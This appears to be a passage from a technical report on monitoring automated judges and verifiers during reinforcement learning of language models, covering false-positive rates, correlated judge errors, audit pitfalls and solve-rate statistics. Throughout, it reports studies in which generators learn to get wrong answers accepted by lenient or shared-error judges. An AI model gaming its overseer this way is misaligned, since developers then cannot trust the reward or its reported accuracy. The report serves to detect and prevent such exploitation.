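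FPR can rise even when the generator is not exploiting the overseer. Suppose that half of a generator's wrong answers are blunders, which the overseer accepts 10% of the time, and half are subtle errors, which it accepts 50% of the time. The FPR is 0.3. If training removes all the blunders, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the FPR rises to 0.5, because only the subtle errors are left. But wrongly accepted answers fall from 12% to 10% of all answers. Logging that share, (1 − accuracy) × FPR, next to the FPR is helpful.

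The FPR also becomes harder to measure as the generator improves. With 200 labelled answers and 60% accuracy, 80 answers are wrong, and an FPR of 0.2 has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, only 20 answers are wrong, and the standard error doubles to 8.9 points. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Kenton and colleagues reduce the noise by adding the four counts over a window of neighbouring steps and computing one MCC from the totals. Averaging the MCCs of individual steps would give a step with very few wrong answers as much weight as any other. When the overseer votes several times on each answer, as their judge does, developers can replace the TPR and FPR with the average vote on right answers and on wrong answers, and the pass-rate identity still holds exactly.

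### A frozen judge under training pressure

In their debate study, Kenton and colleagues tracked these measures throughout full training runs. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation questions. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, simulating a future in which overseers are weaker than the models they grade. In the runs that used the judge, the researchers kept the true answers out of the reward and used them only to measure the generator's accuracy and the judge's MCC.

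In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily as reward rose and accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer. Peak validation accuracy was 0.747 with the critic and 0.726 without it. A run rewarded with the true answers reached 0.773, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that run.

These results come from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so some of the judge's apparent robustness may reflect slower training. A run without a critic at the lower rate would help settle this.

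MCC fell along with accuracy, as a warning signal should, but the study did not measure a lead time between them. The study suggests that a modest set of labelled questions can be enough to detect exploitation. When the researchers trained the generator on only 20% of the questions, its ability to convince the judge carried over to unseen questions better than its ability to solve them. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, labels on a separate set of questions should reveal exploitation that the generator learned on other questions.

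### The rate of decline and the starting level

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. Its MCC was most stable in the longer debate, where the generator replies to the critic, and least stable with no critic. The weaker judge's MCC in the longer debate started lower than the standard judge's in the shorter debate but declined at a similar rate, and the generator's accuracy was nearly the same in both cases. They conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a lower level slows learning.

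This is one comparison, but it makes sense given how J affects training. A low but steady J shrinks every useful update, whereas a falling J suggests that the generator is learning to get wrong answers accepted. In another experiment with the weak judge, prompting both players to mislead it lowered its MCC but left peak accuracy about the same, so a fixed MCC threshold would have triggered a false alarm.

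The level also depends on how developers define a right answer. Dash and colleagues tested two verifiers on responses from their untrained model, using rule-based checks as the ground truth. They tried both a single verdict on the whole response and a separate verdict on each checklist item, then trained models with each kind. The IFEval score was 73.9% before training.

| Verifier | Verdict on | TPR | FPR | J | IFEval after training |
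|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Whole response | 0.477 | 0.338 | 0.139 | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Each item | 0.873 | 0.283 | 0.590 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole response | 0.552 | 0.291 | 0.261 | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Each item | 0.860 | 0.288 | 0.572 | 85.0% |

The best result came from a verifier with a J of only 0.261. Dash and colleagues point out that a verdict on the whole response also reflects its content, which the rules ignore. If a response follows every formatting rule but answers the question badly, a sensible rejection is counted as an error. J also measures different decisions for whole responses and for single items. These are reasons to keep the labels and the type of verdict fixed during monitoring, and to compare the overseer's J with its own earlier values.

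### Shorter verdicts

Measuring the length of the overseer's responses requires no labels. In the debate study's runs without a critic, the judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. Since the judge's weights were frozen, the change must have come from the solutions it read.

A fall in response length can be a false alarm. The weakened judge's responses grew shorter in every version of the experiment, including the longer debate in which its MCC was most stable. Clearer solutions could also shorten the judge's responses. A sustained fall in length is best used as a cue to label a fresh batch of answers.

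When the overseer is also training, its responses can shrink because its weights have changed. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to verify its solutions. In a version without extended reasoning, average response length fell from over 500 tokens to almost zero within 100 steps, leaving little more than the verdict. This version's verification accuracy stayed well below that of the version that reasoned first.

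### Verifiers that reject everything

Like R-Zero, CoVerRL treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It trains the verifier to accept solutions that reach that answer and reject solutions that reach the rarest one. For comparison, Pan and colleagues combined two existing methods. One rewards agreement with the majority. In the other, the model checks its answer and revises it if the check fails.

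The combination collapsed on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The verifier came to accept almost no right answers and reject nearly all wrong ones. Accuracy after revision dropped from about 0.45 to nearly zero. First-attempt accuracy then broke down too, so the damage spread from verification to problem solving.

Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, and they believe the verifier overfitted to features of the wrong ones. CoVerRL trains on equal numbers of both kinds and did not collapse. But it also replaced PPO with GRPO, so the comparison does not show which change prevented the collapse.

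An overseer that rejects nearly every answer is easier to notice than a lenient one, because the pass rate falls towards zero. But its overall verdict accuracy can still look good when most answers are wrong. After CoVerRL training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 9.8% of AIME 2024 problems correctly on the first attempt, and 48.9% of its verdicts on that benchmark were correct. Rejecting every answer would have raised its verdict accuracy to about 90%. Developers should therefore log the results for right and wrong answers separately.

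Definitions also need checking, because Pan and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. In their successful run, that share stayed at around 5% while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%. In this report's terms, the TPR stayed near 0.95, the FPR fell from 0.78 to about 0.5, and J rose from 0.17 to about 0.45.

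Verifiers can also drift in one direction without collapsing completely. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic whose feedback helps a frozen model revise its answers to school mathematics problems. They tried three rewards based on the revised answer:

- One point if the revised answer was right.
- The revised answer's score minus the original answer's score.
- One point for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right one right, and nothing otherwise.

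Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. The first two rewards made it too conservative, so wrong answers often went uncorrected. These two differ only by the original answer's score, which the critic cannot affect, so we would expect them to behave alike. The third made the critic too aggressive, so it more often turned right answers into wrong ones. Xi and colleagues fixed the problem by first rewarding correct verdicts directly, then adding the reward for successful revisions while keeping part of the verdict reward.

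### Verifiers that grow lenient

Dash and colleagues call the opposite failure "always-yes collapse", in which a model that grades itself approves almost every response. Besides noting that the generator and verifier share weights, they suggest that the responses the generator produces most easily may also be the ones on which the verifier is most overconfident. They therefore argue for checking the verifier on responses from the current model.

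They describe the fall in IFEval during their unprotected run as consistent with always-yes collapse. That is a fair reading, but a rising reward and a falling benchmark score cannot prove it. The verifier may have become more lenient, or the generator may have found answers that the original verifier would also have accepted. Developers can separate these explanations if they save an early copy of the overseer and an early batch of labelled answers:

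1. Run the current overseer on the early answers. A higher FPR than before means that the overseer itself has become more lenient.
2. Run the early overseer on newly labelled answers from the current generator. A higher FPR means that the generator now produces wrong answers that are harder to catch.

Both can happen in the same run, and they need different repairs. Training the verifier on labelled examples addresses leniency directly. Dash and colleagues trained it on such examples and on recent responses labelled with its own confident verdicts, and they penalized "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. In runs of 100 steps, IFEval scores ended between 74.8% and 77.0%, depending on the settings. The unprotected model declined over 400 steps, so these much shorter runs are limited evidence that the repair lasts.

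Sharing weights does not always end this way. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings and uses a frozen copy of that model as a critic, which compares the model's lines of reasoning in pairs. The copy is scheduled to be replaced by the current model every 200 steps. Accuracy on an outside benchmark reached 76.1%, compared with 74.6% without the critic, though each figure comes from a single run. It probably helps that the reward still includes a check against the true answer, and that an answer can win a comparison only if another loses, so the critic cannot raise the average reward by being lenient to every answer.

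Before each replacement of the critic, Fan and colleagues check that the new model's answers are at least as accurate as the current critic's. This check does not test the new model's verdicts, and their human audit of verdicts covered only four cases. Each replacement would be a natural time to test the new critic on labelled pairs, before its errors can influence the next 200 steps.

### Small error rates that grow

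A low FPR at the start of training is weak reassurance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect verifier. They computed the FPR at every step from the 256 answers already sampled for training.

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. The results were worse when the verifier accepted wrong answers that had a feature the model could learn to produce. When it accepted any answer close enough to the true one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, and accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword, final accuracy was 64.3% for one keyword and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model learned a style of answering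 along with each keyword, and the second keyword's style ruined its arithmetic.

Total collapse occurred even when the initial false positive rate was very low. In another comparison, a verifier whose errors were lopsided around the true answer caused collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. The average rate doesn't show which wrong answers the verifier accepts, or whether the model can learn to produce more of them.

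The trend in the FPR is more useful. If the overseer's errors were purely random, the FPR would stay the same throughout training, so a steady rise means that the errors depend on something in the questions or answers that is becoming more common. This might be a harmless change in the types of mistake, as in the blunders example. If accuracy has also stopped improving, exploitation is more likely.

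### When there is no right answer

TPR and FPR don't directly apply to overseers that compare two pieces of writing. Developers can instead measure how often the overseer agrees with a reference evaluator, or have both rate successive checkpoints. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such ratings to track models as they learned to write short stories. The reference evaluator was a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

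In one run, a judge that reasons before its verdict trained a writer of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502. The two scales come from separate fits, so ratings can't be compared between them, but the change on each scale can be converted into a probability. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the judge's ratings imply that it would prefer the later writer about 72% of the time, and the reference's ratings imply that it would prefer the earlier writer about 85% of the time.

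The fall probably looks somewhat larger than it was, because step 320 had the run's highest reference rating and peaks are partly luck. Individual readings were also noisy, with the reference rating going from 577 at step 450 to 502 ten steps later.

A judge that agreed more often with the reference before training was not always the better judge during training. When Raychev and colleagues trained writers with several saved versions of one judge, a version that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs produced a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Across their eight matched comparisons, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often on fixed pairs, but judges that gave only a verdict led to higher peak ratings in seven of the eight.

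All these comparisons depend on the reference's ratings being accurate. The reference belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and supplied the labels that trained them, so the reference and the judges may rate the same bad stories highly, and their ratings would then rise together.

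## Choosing a check that does not share the overseer's errors

Shared errors also affect tasks with clear right answers. When labels are scarce, a second model can help check the overseer, but only if it rejects wrong answers that the overseer accepts. If both models accept the same wrong answers, they will agree more often as the generator learns to write such answers, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answers are right.

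### Wrong answers that get past several judges

Zhou measured this by having a program compare the model's final answers with the correct ones from GSM8K, which the judge never saw and training never used. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to answer in a short fixed format without reasoning at length. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing.

Self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

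Zhou then gave the model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in training. These are the shares they accepted in one of the runs:

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

The 55% comes from the panel's best run, and the average over three runs was 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have passed 24% of wrong answers before self-play and 47% after it. Shared errors therefore nearly doubled the panel's false-positive rate before self-play. After self-play, even a panel of independent judges would have performed poorly, because each judge passed the new wrong answers so often.

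When training rewarded the model only if all three judges accepted, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B's rate also rose, from 56% to 85%, even though it had no role in the reward. Keeping a judge out of the reward is therefore not enough to make it an independent check.

Exploitation does not occur in every run, though. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that a setup is safe.

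Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with GRPO and frozen judges. Across 12 pairings of small Qwen2.5 models with judges, average held-out accuracy never rose by more than four points, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. The better judge, Qwen2.5-7B, limited the damage, accepting about half of the wrong answers late in training, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. With true answers as the reward, the larger of the two models gained 5.4 points but the smaller one made no detectable gain, so flat accuracy alone does not prove the judge is at fault.

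Wang's results also show how a hidden reference can mislead developers. In one pairing, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the model always chose its most likely next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the model more likely to sample answers it already favoured. This also happened with true rewards, so it is not a sign of exploitation. Developers who audit only sampled answers could still mistake it for a new ability, which scoring both kinds of answer avoids.

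### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy is the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so it is at most the first share, (1 − accuracy) × FPR. Since the FPR cannot exceed 1,

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap reaches this limit only when the overseer accepts every answer. Zhou compared the limit with the observed gap in several settings, including TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions:

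| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play | FPR after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, brief answers | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 8B model, brief answers | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 4B model, extended reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | Not reported |

The gap was small where accuracy was high. But with extended reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few of them. A small gap at high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the overseer is sound. In a proposer-solver loop, harder tasks can lower accuracy and give the same lenient overseer many more wrong answers to accept.

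Before training, developers can estimate their exposure to judge inflation by multiplying the judge's initial FPR by 1 − accuracy. Zhou found that settings with a higher product had worse judge inflation under self-play. The product was about 0.51 for the 4B model with brief answers. This pattern may not hold for other judges, since Wang's blind test of predictors computed before training was inconclusive on three new judges.

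### What a second judge adds

The value of a second judge depends on how often both judges accept the same wrong answer. If their false-positive rates are a and b, and φ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong answers, then

P(both accept) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. Requiring both to accept cuts this to 4% if their errors are independent, but only to 12% if the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5. If φ is 1, the second judge adds nothing. Developers can measure φ on a batch of labelled wrong answers, preferably from the current generator.

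For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this formula to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how precise the average vote is and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

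Using models from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in judges' errors. Mixing strong and weak models did more, because the errors of frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. A weaker judge may therefore help expose shared errors even when its verdicts are too inaccurate to use as reward.

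Unanimous judges can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same label, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted a label as right if it matched the majority label of 100 people, and some sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. But neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues trained a generator against their panels. Doing so would probably have exposed more of the judges' common weaknesses.

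A different kind of check may share fewer of the overseer's errors than another language model would. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker given the correct answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. When the two disagree, reading a small sample of those cases can show whether the rules failed to recognize an unusual format or the verifier accepted a wrong answer.

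Running code can also miss errors. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite tested an automated attacker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests.

### Making the judge answer first

An overseer can become more independent even if the model stays the same. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the generator's answer, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the generator's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

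That figure comes from 128 questions and amounts to about one wrong answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer. The results were similar on the full test of 1,319 questions, where the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

The improvement has a simple explanation. If the judge's answer does not depend on the generator's, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its FPR therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems that the generator got wrong:

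FPR ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so the limit on its FPR was 0.07. Its actual FPR was 0.719, which means the generator's answer was influencing the judge despite the instruction to work independently. Developers can use this comparison to test any judge that is supposed to solve problems for itself.

The experiment was a favourable test of the method because the judge could work through each problem at length, while the generator had to answer briefly and was right only about 20% of the time. In an ordinary loop both could reason, and two attempts by the same model would probably share more mistakes. Using the judge's own solutions to set the reward prevented exploitation in Zhou's experiment, with no false positives among about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

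Having a judge solve the problem before it evaluates other solutions can make a weak judge worse. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges select the best of 16 programs and compared the judges' pass rates with the results of hidden tests. Solving the problem first reduced the gap between the two from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

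Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and an automated search kept those that scored best on visible tests and in the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8. Each run produced 96 programs. The table shows how many scored highly but failed hidden tests, in two runs of each setup:

| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
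|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's program accepted badly formed input. In one run, the surviving programs ended with exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's program.

Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses evaluators, suggests having the judge solve each task a few times and grading its solutions with hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect result there may have depended on committing to a good solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts. When Haiku judged without answering first, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Four small tasks provide little evidence about which models make better judges in general, but these results are a good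 reason to test a judge on the tasks it will grade.

### When an audit condemns a good verifier

A check can also flag an overseer that still works. This can happen when a verifier grades only one requirement, such as a checklist item, but the audit compares its scores with whether the whole answer succeeded.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider answers that must meet two requirements, F and M. A verifier scores F alone. The audit measures its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Failed answers either violate F or satisfy F and violate M, so

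AUC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross

- q is the share of failed answers that satisfy F.
- A_own is the AUC when the failed answers are those that violate F, which is the verifier's own task.
- A_cross is the AUC when the failed answers satisfy F and violate only M.

A perfect verifier of F has an A_own of 1. It gives the same score to every answer that satisfies F, so its A_cross is 0.5 and the formula becomes AUC = 1 − q/2. If training teaches the generator to satisfy F but not M, q might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the audit AUC would fall from 0.95 to 0.55 with no change in the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński call this on-policy audit collapse. Youden's J has the same weakness. Measured against overall success, the perfect verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of q, so its J would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

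This happened on GSM8K, where F meant putting the final answer in a box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. The verifier's AUC against overall success fell from 0.919 to 0.506, while A_own stayed above 0.99.

The audit can also rank a worse verifier higher. Suppose a verifier is slightly worse at judging F, with an A_own of 0.9, but its scores also reflect M, which gives it an A_cross of 0.6. It scores higher on the audit than the perfect verifier whenever q is above 0.5. Choosing by this audit would gradually replace verifiers that judge F specifically with ones that predict success in general.

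Retraining the verifier in response to the false alarm can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on designs for heart-signal software, where F meant meeting limits on time and memory. They retrained verifiers on outputs from improved generators, using overall success as the label. The verifiers' AUC for F, measured on outputs from the original generators, fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. With correct labels for F, AUC still fell to about 0.77 in one of four settings, because the new outputs contained so few violations of F. Adding outputs from the original generator to the training data kept AUC at 1.00 in all four.

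The remedy is to label F itself and to keep old violations of F in both the audit and any retraining data. Developers should still label answers from the current generator, because these reveal new kinds of mistake. The old failures show whether the verifier still catches mistakes that the generator has stopped making but could make again. Developers should report results on the two sets separately. Relying on fresh answers alone takes a lot of labelling, because when q is 0.9, about 1,000 labelled failures are needed to find 100 that violate F.

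The formula applies to any verifier of a single requirement. The retraining experiments used small classifiers, so they provide only indirect evidence about how much a language model would forget.

### How much error training can tolerate

An overseer that makes many errors can still train a good model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. During training, one of 12 verifiers graded each response against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then served as the reference for both the verifiers' accuracy and the trained models' scores. On average, Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best verifier, at roughly 1% of the frontier models' grading cost.

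These results are from the hard part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

| Verifier used in training | Agreement with reference | Score of 8B model | Score of 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

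As overseers, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference about equally often, but Gemma doubled the 8B model's score and Qwen3 8B halved it. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Shared weights cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B also harmed the smaller model. An alarm based only on an overseer's agreement with a reference would have missed this failure or stopped several successful runs. Other failures are easier to spot. When LFM2 24B trained the 1.7B model, average response length fell from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps.

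The study may overstate how much error is harmless. Its three reference models may share errors, as the frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues did. A generator could then have learned answers that all three overrate, and Plesner and colleagues did not test for this. Most verifiers also had only one completed run per setting.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three of the same researchers added random errors to the results of unit tests on code. The best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones received the wrong verdict, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. At 50% it was still 0.781, though verdicts at that error rate contain no information about correctness. That score probably reflects what the model could already do and the effect of a separate penalty for bad formatting. Egashira and colleagues found that random errors are also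 the easy case.

False positives may do little harm if the generator does not learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which lax unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The inflated reward would have been a false alarm for collapse, but still a reason to fix the tests, since the generator might have learned to exploit them in a longer run.

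### When there is no correct answer

Moral arguments and other open-ended writing have no answer key, but developers can still check whether an overseer's preferences are consistent. The simplest test is to show the overseer the same two texts in both orders. If it prefers a different text when the order changes, at least one of its choices must be wrong.

Preferences can pass such tests and still be unsound. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma, then used the same weights to judge every pair in both orders. The reward favoured arguments that won consistently, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

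They then tested the model on outside benchmarks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices that changed when the options switched places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent without becoming a better judge of moral questions. Adding four worked examples to the untrained model's prompt had an even sharper effect, cutting order-dependent choices to 2.1% but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Each training setup had only one run, though two variants also showed greater consistency without better judgment.

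These benchmarks suggest several checks that don't need an answer key for the main task. Developers can describe the same dispute to the model from each person's side, since a model that supports both narrators has contradicted itself. They can add a false or loaded premise to a question and see whether the model accepts it. They can include related tasks that have accepted answers, such as the fables, although success on those may not carry over to harder dilemmas.

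The judge needs its own tests because a model's behaviour as an adviser can improve while its verdicts get worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the judge on 15,000 fixed pairs of human-written arguments before and after training. The share of verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, even as the model's own moral choices became more stable. On pairs where the judge gave a consistent verdict both before and after training, agreement with human ratings stayed at about 82%, so a test limited to those pairs would have missed the change. Fixed pairs matter because order has more influence when two texts are close in quality. If a generator's answers became more alike, an unchanged judge would reverse its verdicts on them more often.

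## Reading the distribution of solve rates

The checks described so far need labelled answers, a second model, or both. Solve rates need nothing extra, because the trainer already scores every answer in a rollout group. Their distribution shows whether the tasks still give the solver something to learn from, which the average reward can hide.

### Why middling solve rates teach most

Suppose a solver gets a task right with probability p, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The variance of the reward is then

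p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Variance matters because GRPO learns by comparing the right and wrong answers within a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how large the resulting update is. If k of G answers are right, then

update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (mean direction of right answers − mean direction of wrong answers)

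An answer's direction is the change in the model's weights that would make that answer more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 16 answers, it is 0.5 if eight are right and 0.24 if only one is. The lone right answer has a large advantage, but its group counts only about half as much as an evenly split one. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it counts about a quarter as much. The formula leaves out the limit on update size and the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

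The chance of a zero-variance group is the chance that all the answers are right plus the chance that all are wrong:

P(zero variance) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Solve rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the extreme case of training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The pull towards the reference model dominated the update.

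Mixed groups don't guarantee fast learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems, including some that earlier work had called unlearnable. Reward on those problems rose, but at about a third of the rate for problems classed as learnable. More than a fifth of the slow problems produced mixed groups at least as often as the average learnable problem.

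### What the average hides

Two sets of tasks can have the same average solve rate of 0.5, and the same average reward, but differ in how many groups have zero variance. In the first set, the solver has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. In the second, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With groups of eight attempts, 0.8% of groups in the first set have zero variance, compared with 100% in the second.

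Real task sets fall in between. Bay and Yearick used solve rates from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and never solved 4.0%. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would have zero variance, and drawing groups from the recorded answers gave almost the same figure.

Developers should log a histogram of solve rates. With groups of eight, this means counting how many groups had zero right answers, how many had one, and so on up to eight. They should plot the all-pass and all-fail counts as separate curves. If 25% of groups fail completely and 15% pass completely, the zero-variance share is 40%. If the solver then improved or the tasks became easier, those figures could change to 10% and 30%, and the share would still be 40%.

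Three details of the training setup can distort the counts:

- Some trainers discard zero-variance groups and sample replacements, a method called dynamic sampling. Developers need to count the groups before this step, or the logged share will always be zero. The number of replacements is also informative, since a share of 44% means sampling about 1.8 groups for each usable one.
- Bonuses for format or length can create variance in a group whose answers are all wrong. The histogram should use the right-or-wrong verdict, not the total reward.
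- When each answer's reward is the fraction of the group that matches it, an even split between two answers has zero variance, because every answer earns 0.5. So does a group in which every answer is different. Developers should log the size of the largest cluster of matching answers as well.

### The advantage collapse rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the share of zero-variance groups as the advantage collapse rate, the fraction of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. "Collapse" here means that advantages fall to zero within single groups, so a run with a high rate can still learn from its other groups.

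They tested whether the rate early in training predicts the final result. They trained Qwen2.5 models on fixed sets of mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, in 245 configurations that combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500, and it explained 62% of the variation. The fitted line was

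final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × advantage collapse rate

By this formula, a configuration with an early rate of 0.2 would finish at about 45% and one with a rate of 0.6 at about 34%.

This relationship is strong, but it is limited evidence for early warning. Model size and problem difficulty affect both numbers. A small model on hard problems will produce many all-fail groups and also finish with low accuracy, whether or not the first causes the second. The comparison is also between configurations, so it can help developers choose one, but it doesn't show that a rising all-fail rate within a run precedes a decline. These runs also used a fixed problem set and a reliable checker, so they had no proposer that could degrade or overseer that the model could exploit.

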